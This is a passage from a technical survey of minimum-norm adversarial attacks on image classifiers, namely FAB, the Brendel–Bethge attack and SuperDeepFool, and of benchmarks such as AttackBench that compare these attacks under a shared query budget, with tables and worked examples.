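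Whenever the model mislabels the new point, FAB saves that point if it is the closest to the original image so far. FAB then takes a backward step, moving 10% of the way back to the original, and continues from there. A run therefore crosses the boundary many times, as a DDN run does.

After the last iteration, the attack uses three forward passes to search the line between the original image and the best adversarial example. It estimates by linear interpolation where the margin reaches zero. If the margin is 2 at the original image and −0.5 at the adversarial example, the estimate is 80% of the way from the original to the adversarial example.

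On the curved example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², starting from (0.5, 0.5), three iterations of FAB give l2 perturbations of 0.700, 0.474 and 0.471; the smallest possible is 0.464. The final search doesn't help here because f falls increasingly fast along the line, so every estimated crossing lies slightly short of the boundary, where the label is still correct.

FAB can also restart from random points. It places them at half the length of the best perturbation found so far.

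### FAB against DeepFool

These are the average perturbation sizes on the images where each attack succeeded, with up to 100 restarts for FAB:

| Network | DeepFool, l-infinity | FAB, l-infinity | DeepFool, l2 | Carlini–Wagner, l2 | FAB, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.078 | 0.066 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, l-infinity-trained | 0.508 | 0.326 | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, l2-trained | 0.249 | 0.170 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
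| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, DeepFool's l2 perturbations were more than four times as long as FAB's. On the other networks they were 13% to 38% longer. FAB's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack was very small except on the adversarially trained MNIST networks.

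Restarts explain only a small part of the fourfold gap. With an l2 limit of 2 on the same network, DeepFool left 91.6% accuracy, PGD with 100 starts left 57.8%, one run of FAB left 15.6%, and ten runs of FAB left 1.8%. Croce and Hein also enabled FAB's additions one at a time under l-infinity. On its own, the pull towards the original image improved on DeepFool, and it still helped when the backward step was already enabled.

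Like DeepFool, FAB is unaffected by the scale of the logits, which is why it succeeded in the AutoAttack tests on the 2020 network with a changed training loss, where the cross-entropy attack failed. When Croce and Hein divided that network's logits by a million, its accuracy under PGD fell from 90.2% to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB still fails against other kinds of masking, as it did against k-Winners-Take-All in the same tests.

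FAB is also weaker than PGD on some networks with ordinary adversarial training. On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network at a perturbation limit of 0.35, FAB left 23.8% accuracy after 100 runs, compared with 13.8% for PGD. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD gave the lowest l2 robust accuracy in 14 of 15 tests, though by only 1.5 points on average. However, PGD took 31,900 seconds to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five limits, while FAB took 12,093 seconds to produce the whole curve of robustness against perturbation size.

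### One gradient per class

Like DeepFool, FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration. It also makes two forward passes each time, so 100 iterations take about 1,200 queries with ten classes and would take about 100,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Software can compute all the gradients together, but the computation and memory required still grow with the number of classes.

Croce and Hein's remedy is a targeted version that chooses one wrong class in advance and always projects onto that class's boundary. Each iteration needs the gradient of only one logit difference, so it takes three queries regardless of the number of classes. Any wrong label counts as success, even if it isn't the chosen one. Each restart targets the next most likely class.

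AutoAttack runs the targeted version against nine classes, which takes about 2,700 queries per image. An image that withstands all four of AutoAttack's components takes about 9,700 queries in total. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version almost always reduced robust accuracy further than the original FAB, so searching one class at a time seems to make the attack stronger as well as save queries. On MNIST, the original version was almost always better.

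### The Brendel–Bethge attack

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, approach the boundary from the other side. Their attack, now known as the Brendel–Bethge attack, adds gradients to the label-only Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently, in their tests the nearest such image in the dataset. Up to ten bisection steps bring this image to the boundary. From the current point x̃, the attack then finds the step δ that solves

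minimise ‖x̃ + δ − x‖_p subject to m(x̃) + ∇m(x̃)·δ = 0, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Here x is the original image and m is the margin. The step goes as close to the original as possible while staying on the linearised boundary, within the trust region and in the valid pixel range. The trust-region limit r is the attack's only important setting. Standard solvers were too slow for images, so Brendel and colleagues wrote their own for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity. These solvers add little to the running time.

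On the curved example, the attack starts from the boundary point (1.732, 0.5), at a distance of 1.232 from the original input, and each step is limited to a length of 0.3. The first step moves along the tangent to (1.505, 0.696), and the distances after the first five steps are 1.024, 0.791, 0.594, 0.482 and 0.465. DeepFool reaches the boundary sooner, but this attack starts with an adversarial example and uses every gradient to bring it closer to the original input.

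These are the median l2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

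The improvement is large only on the first two networks. On the Mądry MNIST network, where FAB averaged 1.12, two attacks that start on opposite sides of the boundary found nearly the same distance, which suggests that the true minimum is not far below that distance.

Brendel and colleagues think their attack is less sensitive to masked gradients because it stays near the boundary, where gradients are most likely to be useful. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), one reviewer asked why this would be so and called the comparison of attack budgets "a bit convoluted".

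The reviewer's concern about the budgets was reasonable. The paper reports that the l2 attack comes close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, but those figures use the best settings chosen separately for each point on the query curve. The full baseline ran eight settings five times each for 1,000 steps, or 40,000 steps per image. Using one setting made results only 4% worse, but also cutting to one repetition made them 15% to 19% worse, about the same loss as for PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The trust region needs little tuning, since making it a hundred times too large or too small worsened results by less than 15%.

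### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, adds a single operation to DeepFool:

1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, and call the total perturbation so far r.
2. At the new point, compute w, the gradient of the new label's logit minus the gradient of the original label's.
3. Replace r with its projection onto w, which is (r·w / ‖w‖₂²) w.
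4. If this brings back the original label, return to step 1 from the projected point. Otherwise stop.

A line search can then shorten the result until it lies on the boundary.

A minimal l2 perturbation has to be perpendicular to the boundary where it ends, and w is the perpendicular direction at the point DeepFool reached. Projecting r onto w multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them, which leaves r unchanged if it already lies along w. A cosine of 0.14 shrinks the perturbation to 14% of its length, which will usually bring back the original label and start another round of DeepFool. When DeepFool's point lies exactly on the boundary, the projected point is the same as FAB's P(x₀) without the pixel limits. FAB gives that point a weight of at most 0.1, while SuperDeepFool moves all the way to it.

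On the curved example, DeepFool's perturbation is (0.162, 0.647). The projection changes it to (0.095, 0.657), which only reduces its length from 0.667 to 0.664 but makes its direction almost exactly right. The label stays wrong, so the loop ends after one round. The line search then shortens the perturbation to 0.464, which matches the minimum to three decimal places. Shortening DeepFool's own perturbation gave 0.466.

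Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the two operations on a small CIFAR-10 network:

| DeepFool steps per round | Projections per round | Median l2 size | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0 | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 30 |
| until the label changes | 1 | 0.10 | 32 |

They suspect that repeated projections undo the progress that DeepFool has made towards the boundary.

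### How far DeepFool is from perpendicular

The case for the projection rests on measurements of the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end, on three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.21 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbation ran almost parallel to the local boundary. DeepFool also overshot the boundary, as most of its perturbations on this network still worked when shortened by nearly 10%. Overshooting can distort the cosine, because the gradient beyond the boundary may differ from the gradient on it. However, even after Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened the perturbations to end at the boundary, many were still far from perpendicular to it.

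SuperDeepFool's cosine of 0.72 still corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. Corners in the decision boundary of a ReLU network may explain some of this angle, but the figure is not evidence that the attack has found the minimum perturbation.

DeepFool's errors can also distort comparisons between models. Adding max-pooling layers to a ResNet-18 raised the median distance found by DeepFool from 0.40 to 0.90, as if robustness had more than doubled. The median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool, and from 0.19 to 0.23 with ALMA.

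### Distances and gradient counts

The table gives median l2 distances, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets. A dash means the paper doesn't report DeepFool on that network.

| Network | DeepFool | DDN | FMN | ALMA | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.17 (1,000) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 1.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 0.85 (100) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
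| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.26 (14) | 0.13 (100) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | – | 0.73 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.68 (100) | 0.77 (210) | 0.65 (46) |
| MNIST, plain | – | 1.36 (1,000) | 1.37 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | 1.36 (10,000) | 1.34 (67) |
| MNIST, certified training | 5.31 (43) | 1.46 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | 1.26 (1,000) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

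On the ordinary ResNet-50, the median perturbation is about 70% smaller than DeepFool's and takes only 14 more gradients to compute. On the certified MNIST network, which was trained for provable robustness, it is about three quarters smaller and takes nine more gradients.

Compared with the other attacks, SuperDeepFool mainly saves computation. Its perturbations on the two ImageNet networks are only slightly smaller than those of the best competing attack, but on the ordinary Wide ResNet it took 0.48 seconds, while FMN, DDN, ALMA and FAB took between 1.42 and 2.33 seconds.

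### The claim of superiority

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that SuperDeepFool consistently finds smaller perturbations than the best earlier attacks, using the fewest gradients. All the supporting figures come from their own runs. Cinà and colleagues warn more generally that each new attack beats its predecessors in tests with different settings and query counts, which leads to over-optimistic results.

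The gradient counts favour SuperDeepFool because the paper ran DDN, FMN, ALMA and FAB with both 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported whichever gave the better result. The extra iterations may have improved FMN's median only slightly, so comparing its 1,000 gradients with SuperDeepFool's 37 doesn't show how many each needs to reach the same distance. ALMA's 0.10 with 100 gradients is a fairer comparison, and that is less than three times SuperDeepFool's gradient count, compared with 27 times for FMN.

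On the certified MNIST network, ALMA's median perturbation was 8% shorter than SuperDeepFool's. FMN's was also slightly shorter, although FMN succeeded on only 89% of images and SuperDeepFool on all of them. The DDN entry for this network looks wrong. The network is probably the CROWN-IBP one that Rony and colleagues tested, because the ALMA and FMN medians match theirs, but in their tests DDN reached 1.46 after only 100 iterations and 0.97 after 1,000. If 0.97 is right, DDN's 1,000-iteration run found perturbations 29% shorter than SuperDeepFool's.

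Results on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also contradict the claim. With a line search added to every attack, ALMA had the smallest median perturbation on one (0.71, compared with 0.73), and DDN tied with SuperDeepFool at 1.04 on the other. The line search matters more for DeepFool, whose median on an ordinary Wide ResNet fell from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool's median was still much lower, at 0.09, so the projection must account for most of the improvement.

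FAB's gradient counts are hard to interpret. With ten classes, 1,000 iterations should take 10,000 gradients, which matches the MNIST rows. By the same calculation, 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 should take 1,000 gradients, but the table lists 100 for one network and 210 for another.

Nearly all the SuperDeepFool tests use l2. An l-infinity version had a median perturbation of 0.019 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.024 for FMN and 0.025 for FAB. This gap of about 20% needs an independent check, because strong l-infinity attacks on similar networks usually agree within a few per cent. A targeted version found slightly smaller perturbations than FMN and DDN but failed on 1.8% of images, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't know why. They also acknowledge that masked gradients can defeat the attack and that geometric attacks are harder than PGD to adapt to a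 particular defence.

### Training on SuperDeepFool examples

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool examples and compared it with one that other researchers had trained on DDN examples. The SuperDeepFool network's median distance under ALMA was 1.06, compared with 0.71 for the DDN network. Its clean accuracy was nearly two points higher, and the average curvature of its loss was about a quarter of the other network's. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was at least five points higher at l2 limits of 0.3 and 0.4, but at 0.5 the two networks were almost equal, at 68.1% and 67.5%.

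### A changed AutoAttack

The paper also replaces AutoAttack's slowest component, the targeted version of APGD, with ten iterations of SuperDeepFool. The modified AutoAttack scales down any perturbation that exceeds the size limit. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with an l2 limit of 0.5, the change cut the number of gradient computations by 23% to 65%.

Robust accuracy should stay the same or fall if the replacement is at least as strong. On one network it rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the changed version missed adversarial examples that the original had found. It stayed the same on another network and fell on the other four, by up to 4.2 points. The paper says that the two components succeed on nearly the same images, differing on only a handful of 1,000, but a difference of 4.2 points would be 42 images.

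Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried running SuperDeepFool before the full AutoAttack. The combination was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack alone, and it keeps all of AutoAttack's original attacks available for images on which SuperDeepFool fails.

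## 2024–2026: Comparing attacks under one query budget

The comparisons that developers publish alongside their own attacks often contradict one another, as the two sets of DDN results for the certified MNIST network did. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces such conflicts to differences in test models, measures, code and number of queries.

The choice of measure alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose the first finds distances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 on five images, and the second finds 0.5 on all five. The first has the smaller median, 0.4 compared with 0.5, but at a perturbation limit of 0.5 it succeeds on only 60% of the images, while the second succeeds on all of them.

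### AttackBench

AttackBench (2024) runs all attacks on the same models with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each norm separately, from six software libraries and the original developers' code. They kept the default settings, except that they shortened most versions of the Carlini–Wagner search to fit the limit.

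Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Two of the nine were undefended, and most of the others had some form of adversarial training. One of the CIFAR-10 networks used k-Winners-Take-All, the 2020 defence with misleading gradients. On ImageNet, they ran only 35 implementations, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They report 815 experiments in total, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

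A wrapper around each model counts passes and enforces the limit without changes to the attack code. After 2,000 passes, it returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for any input, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because some attack code returns its last result instead of its best one.

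### The optimality index

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. These distances give a reference curve, and an attack scores well if its own robustness-perturbation curve is close to it. Scionis and colleagues print the index for attack a as

index(a) = [ρ(0)·ε_min − area(a)] / [ρ(0)·ε_min − area(best)].

Here ρ(0) is the model's clean accuracy, and ε_min is the perturbation size at which the reference curve reaches zero. Each area is measured under its curve from 0 to ε_min. An attack scores 0 if it finds no perturbation smaller than ε_min, and 1 if it matches the best distance on every image. The formula in the 2025 version of the AttackBench paper has the accuracy at the far end of the curve in place of ρ(0), but the explanation after it makes clear that this term should be clean accuracy.

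In this example with two attacks and five images, the model already misclassifies the first image:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area up to 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Index | 0.875 | 0.94 | 1 |

The area is the average distance, with any distance above 0.9 counted as 0.9. Clean accuracy is 0.8, so ρ(0)·ε_min is 0.72, and A's index is (0.72 − 0.44)/(0.72 − 0.40) = 0.875.

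An attack's index depends partly on the results of other attacks. If a new attack found a distance of 0.1 for image 2, A's index would drop to 0.82 even though A's own results hadn't changed. The hardest image also has a large effect on the index. If the best distance for image 5 were 9 instead of 0.9, and A found nothing shorter, A's index would rise to 0.99 with no change on the other four images. An index of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are 1% too long, and indexes for different models or norms are hard to compare.

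### The leading attacks

Averaging the index over the models gives each attack's overall score. These are the leaders for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Score | Passes | ImageNet leader | Score | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 1,998 | σ-zero | 99.8% | 1,998 |
| l1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 1,990 | APGD | 98.0% | 1,366 |
| l2 | DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 | DDN | 98.6% | 2,000 |
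| l-infinity | targeted APGD | 97.6% | 1,213 | targeted APGD | 99.2% | 1,416 |

Only the l0 norm has a clear winner, with FMN second at 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. Under l2, APGD tied with DDN on CIFAR-10 with about a quarter fewer passes. The ImageNet scores may be higher partly because the smaller pool there gave a weaker reference.

The older attacks, which used fewer passes, did much worse. On CIFAR-10 under l2, DeepFool scored 40.6% with 511 passes, and the one-step gradient method scored 37.9% with 61. Under l-infinity, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% with 60 passes, higher than DeepFool's 46.8% with 257. Here the sign method used a search over ten perturbation sizes, whereas the original DeepFool comparison had put it at a disadvantage by using a single preset ε.

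DeepFool normally finishes in a few iterations. Its figure of 511 passes is high because it used 1,995 passes per image, nearly the whole budget, on the certified network. On the other four networks, it used between 101 and 181.

### How one model changes the ranking

The per-model scores also show how much the CIFAR-10 ranking depends on the choice of test models. These are l2 scores in per cent, with the average number of passes in the last column:

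| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarially trained | Average | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 1,996 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 1,530 |
| Trust region | 89.1 | 70.2 | 79.6 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 722 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 | 1,986 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 | 1,732 |
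| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 511 |
| One-step gradient | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 61 |

FAB and DeepFool, which rely on a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, almost completely failed on the k-Winners-Take-All network. Without that network, FAB would average 94.0% and come second to DDN, and DeepFool would average about 50%. ALMA had the highest score on the adversarially trained network and tied for the highest on the undefended one. For testing only ordinary adversarially trained models, the columns for those models are more relevant than the average.

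An attack doesn't score higher on the index for using fewer queries. Under l-infinity, one version of the trust-region attack scored 91.4% on the adversarially trained network with 65 passes. Targeted APGD scored 99.8% there with 1,573 passes, and the sign method scored 60.3% with 60. For someone limited to about 60 passes per image, the trust-region attack is by far the best of these, although it isn't among the overall leaders.

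Some of the low scores are suspect. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass, so it can't have searched for a perturbation. It succeeded on 5.2% of images against the undefended network, presumably those the network already misclassified. Its index should be about zero by the formula, but the extended version of the AttackBench paper lists 66.2%. The calculation must have treated some failures differently from the formula, so scores for attacks with low success rates aren't reliable. This doesn't affect the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

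### Fixed-budget attacks with a size search

Cinà and colleagues found APGD's minimal distances by searching over perturbation sizes, which left about 100 steps for each size. A minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 steps in one run, yet APGD matched or beat the minimum-norm attacks under l2 and l-infinity on CIFAR-10.

Even the basic iterative method, from 2016, scored 94.6% under l-infinity on CIFAR-10 when combined with a binary search over perturbation sizes, compared with 90.8% for PDPGD and 90.4% for FMN. Finding a direction is relatively easy under l-infinity because most entries move by the full ε, and 100 steps are often enough. Using queries to search over sizes is therefore less of a disadvantage than it seems, because each halving of the interval makes the distance more precise, while later steps improve the minimum-norm attacks only slightly. On ImageNet, the methods scored almost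 the same, with FMN and PDPGD at 98.2% and the basic iterative method at 98.0%.

A good direction is harder to find for l0, because the attack must select which few input entries to change as well as how to change them. A fixed-budget attack has to do both in a short run, and start again for every perturbation size. PGD-l0, an attack of this kind, scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, far below σ-zero.

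Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so that a very small or very large gradient doesn't determine the step size. Fewer use momentum or the Adam optimiser, and none uses a fixed step size. The benchmark compared finished attacks and did not change one feature at a time to test its effect.

### The same attack in different software

Switching to another library's version of an attack can change the score more than switching to a different attack:

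| Attack and test | Better version | Score | Worse version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, l1, CIFAR-10 | original | 90.9% | ART | 25.6% |
| Basic iterative, l2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox | 88.3% | ART | 22.6% |
| FMN, l2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib | 90.8% | Foolbox | 53.9% |
| APGD, l2, ImageNet | AdvLib | 95.9% | original | 36.2% |
| APGD, l-infinity, ImageNet | AdvLib | 97.0% | original | 39.1% |

ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) runs APGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. Under a query budget, the extra starts at each perturbation size use up the queries before the search reaches small perturbations. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. But the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10, and the paper's ImageNet table also lists the original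 l2 code among the versions with similar results, so the 36.2% figure needs checking.

DDN's score depends on whether it rounds its images to 256 levels. On the confidence-calibrated network, the AdvLib version scored 82.4%, while a variant that presumably skips the rounding scored 98.0%.

The Brendel–Bethge attack scored only 30.9% under l2, although its developers had reported some of the smallest perturbations of their time. Foolbox's version succeeded on 5.4% of images on the undefended network, after 634 forward passes and no backward passes. It evidently never found a usable starting image, so the score reflects almost nothing about the attack's gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues also found that the original code crashes if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point. On the benchmark's project page, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that such mistakes may have inflated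 published results.

The benchmark's online leaderboard stores each attack's perturbation distance for every image, so new attacks can be added without rerunning the old ones. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues still named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best.

### Dividing the queries among several attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so every attack missed smaller perturbations that some other attack found. Running all of them and keeping the best result would fix this but take many queries. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, looks for a small combination of attacks that nearly matches the full pool's result.

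Scionis and colleagues began with seven minimum-norm attacks, each of which could use up to 1,000 queries per run. Most could also start from five random points or aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure then built the combination on 17 defended models:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, calculate how much the average index would rise if it received more queries, in multiples of 100.
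3. Divide each rise by the number of extra queries, and make the change with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the total budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

Suppose giving 200 queries to FMN would raise the average index from 0.90 to 0.95, and giving 800 to PDPGD would raise it to 0.98. The gains per query are 0.00025 and 0.0001, so the procedure gives FMN the 200 queries. It may not find the best combination, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

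Scionis and colleagues saved the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each one extends the previous one, so a tester can stop at 4,000 and continue later without starting again. At 12,000 queries, the shares were:

| Norm | Queries for each attack |
|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| l1 | APGD_min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| l2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD_min 2,900 |
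| l-infinity | APGD_min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

PDGD is PDPGD without the proximal step. DDN had led the AttackBench ranking and was in the l2 pool, but it received no queries. An attack improves a combination only on images where it finds a smaller perturbation than the other members do, so even a strong attack can be redundant. The l2 combination gives ALMA its full first run of 1,000 queries at every level, despite ALMA's low average in AttackBench. Nearly all of the 17 models were adversarially trained, and ALMA does best on such models.

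APGD_min is a new minimum-norm version of APGD that doesn't need a separate run for each perturbation size. It sets and adjusts the perturbation size much as FMN does, and changes the step size in proportion. At each checkpoint, the attack can halve its step size and continue from the best adversarial example found so far.

### The combinations against AutoAttack

The main test used 13 defended models that had not been used to build the combinations, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at only one ε per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and joined the points with straight lines. This let them compare the two methods over the whole curve as well as at the usual limits, which for CIFAR-10 are 12 under l1, 0.5 under l2 and 8/255 under l-infinity.

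| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average index, 4,000 queries | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Average index, 12,000 queries | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| The same at the usual limit | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average change in robust accuracy at the usual limit | −0.6 points | −1.5 points | +0.2 points |
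| AutoAttack's average queries at the usual limit | 1,600 | 4,300 | 5,100 |

A negative change means the combination found more adversarial examples. The result is strongest for l2, where even the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual limit on all 13 models, with about the same average number of queries. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination.

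AutoAttack keeps a small lead at the usual l-infinity limit. It did better on eight models, tied on four and did worse on one, and used less than half as many queries on average. The largest difference was 0.9 points, or nine images out of 1,000. Researchers have tuned attacks for this norm and these limits for years, and there is little left to gain.

The l1 result depends on how many queries the combination receives. At 4,000, it already used more queries than AutoAttack on every model, but at the usual limit it matched or beat AutoAttack on only two of the 13. AutoAttack needs few queries under l1 because most images are misclassified early in the attack. The combination uses all its queries on every image, but it gives the robust accuracy at every ε. AutoAttack needed ten separate runs to produce a comparable curve.

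The comparison over whole curves slightly favours the combinations. The reference comes from the same pool as the combinations, and AutoAttack is not in that pool, so a shorter perturbation that only AutoAttack finds doesn't improve the reference. The straight lines may also make AutoAttack look weaker, because they lie above the true curve wherever it flattens out. Neither problem affects the l2 advantage at the usual limit, where the two methods are compared by counting misclassified images.

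### Defence rankings along the curve

With distances for 30 defended models, Scionis and colleagues could also check how far a ranking depends on the chosen ε. They give each defence an index of its own, the area under its curve divided by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the distance of whichever defence held out longest. The table compares five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under l2:

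| Perturbations used in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 | Rank | Defence index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| l-infinity | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| l-infinity | 70.9% | 5 | 58.3% | 9 |
| l1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

The l1-trained model moves from 14th place to third because its accuracy falls more slowly beyond 0.5. Changing the norm also changes the rankings. The best CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity ranks 16th under l2, 14th under l1 and 13th under l0.

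The defence index gives every perturbation size equal weight, because the area under a curve is the average distance. That weighting is itself a choice, although Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that doesn't require anyone to choose an ε. Suppose one defence has distances of 0.6 on all four test images and another has 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. At ε = 0.5 their robust accuracies are 100% and 50%, but their average distances are 0.6 and 0.75, so the index ranks the second defence higher even though it fails on half of the images at that ε. If only faint perturbations matter in an application, robust accuracy at a small ε is the better guide.

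The defences ranked in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, so the smallest budget is usually enough to rank them. It can also be enough to reject a new defence. More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if the new defence's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve at 12,000, the remaining 8,000 can't reverse the order, though a stronger attack on the established defence could.

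### Missing attacks and overlapping authorship

Neither pool includes SuperDeepFool or an attack that computes Hessian products. AttackBench includes the trust-region attack, but that attack drops its Hessian term on ReLU networks. The claim that SuperDeepFool finds the smallest l2 perturbations with the fewest gradients has therefore not been tested under a common budget, nor has whether second derivatives improve attacks enough to justify the extra passes.

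Both pools contain only white-box gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly evaluate defences that hide their gradients. On such a model, every attack in the pool may fail on the same images, and an attack could score close to 100% even though the true minimum perturbation is much smaller than any the pool found. AutoAttack's Square Attack component, which needs no gradients, gives some protection against this.

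Several researchers behind the benchmarks also developed attacks that the benchmarks test. Members of the AttackBench team developed σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA, as well as the AdvLib library, which supplied many of the best-scoring implementations. Some of the same people worked on *Adversarial Frontiers*, which introduced APGD_min. There is no sign that this overlap decided the results. Outsiders developed APGD and PDPGD, which lead under l1 and l-infinity, and the 2026 l2 combination leaves out DDN. Other groups can repeat the tests because the code is public, but an independent ranking would still be useful.

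### The pool's best result and the true minimum

The accuracy of the reference curve depends on the pool of attacks, and earlier tests with exact solvers suggest how large the error might be. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi's pool came within about 4% of the true minimum on average, much closer than the Carlini–Wagner attack alone came in tests by Carlini, Katz and colleagues.

A 4% error would matter when comparing the top attacks. If every best distance in the five-image example were 4% above the true minimum, the reference curve would have an index of about 97% against the true distances. That roughly 3-point shortfall is larger than the differences between AutoAttack and the 12,000-query combinations, which range from 0.3 to 2.4 points before rounding. The comparisons can still show which method found shorter perturbations, but not how much shorter the shortest possible ones are.

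Exact solvers can't settle this for the networks in either benchmark, which are far too large. In 2022, Brau and colleagues developed fast estimates of an input's l2 distance to the decision boundary. They could bound the error of these estimates without an exact solution, but only for inputs close enough to the boundary.
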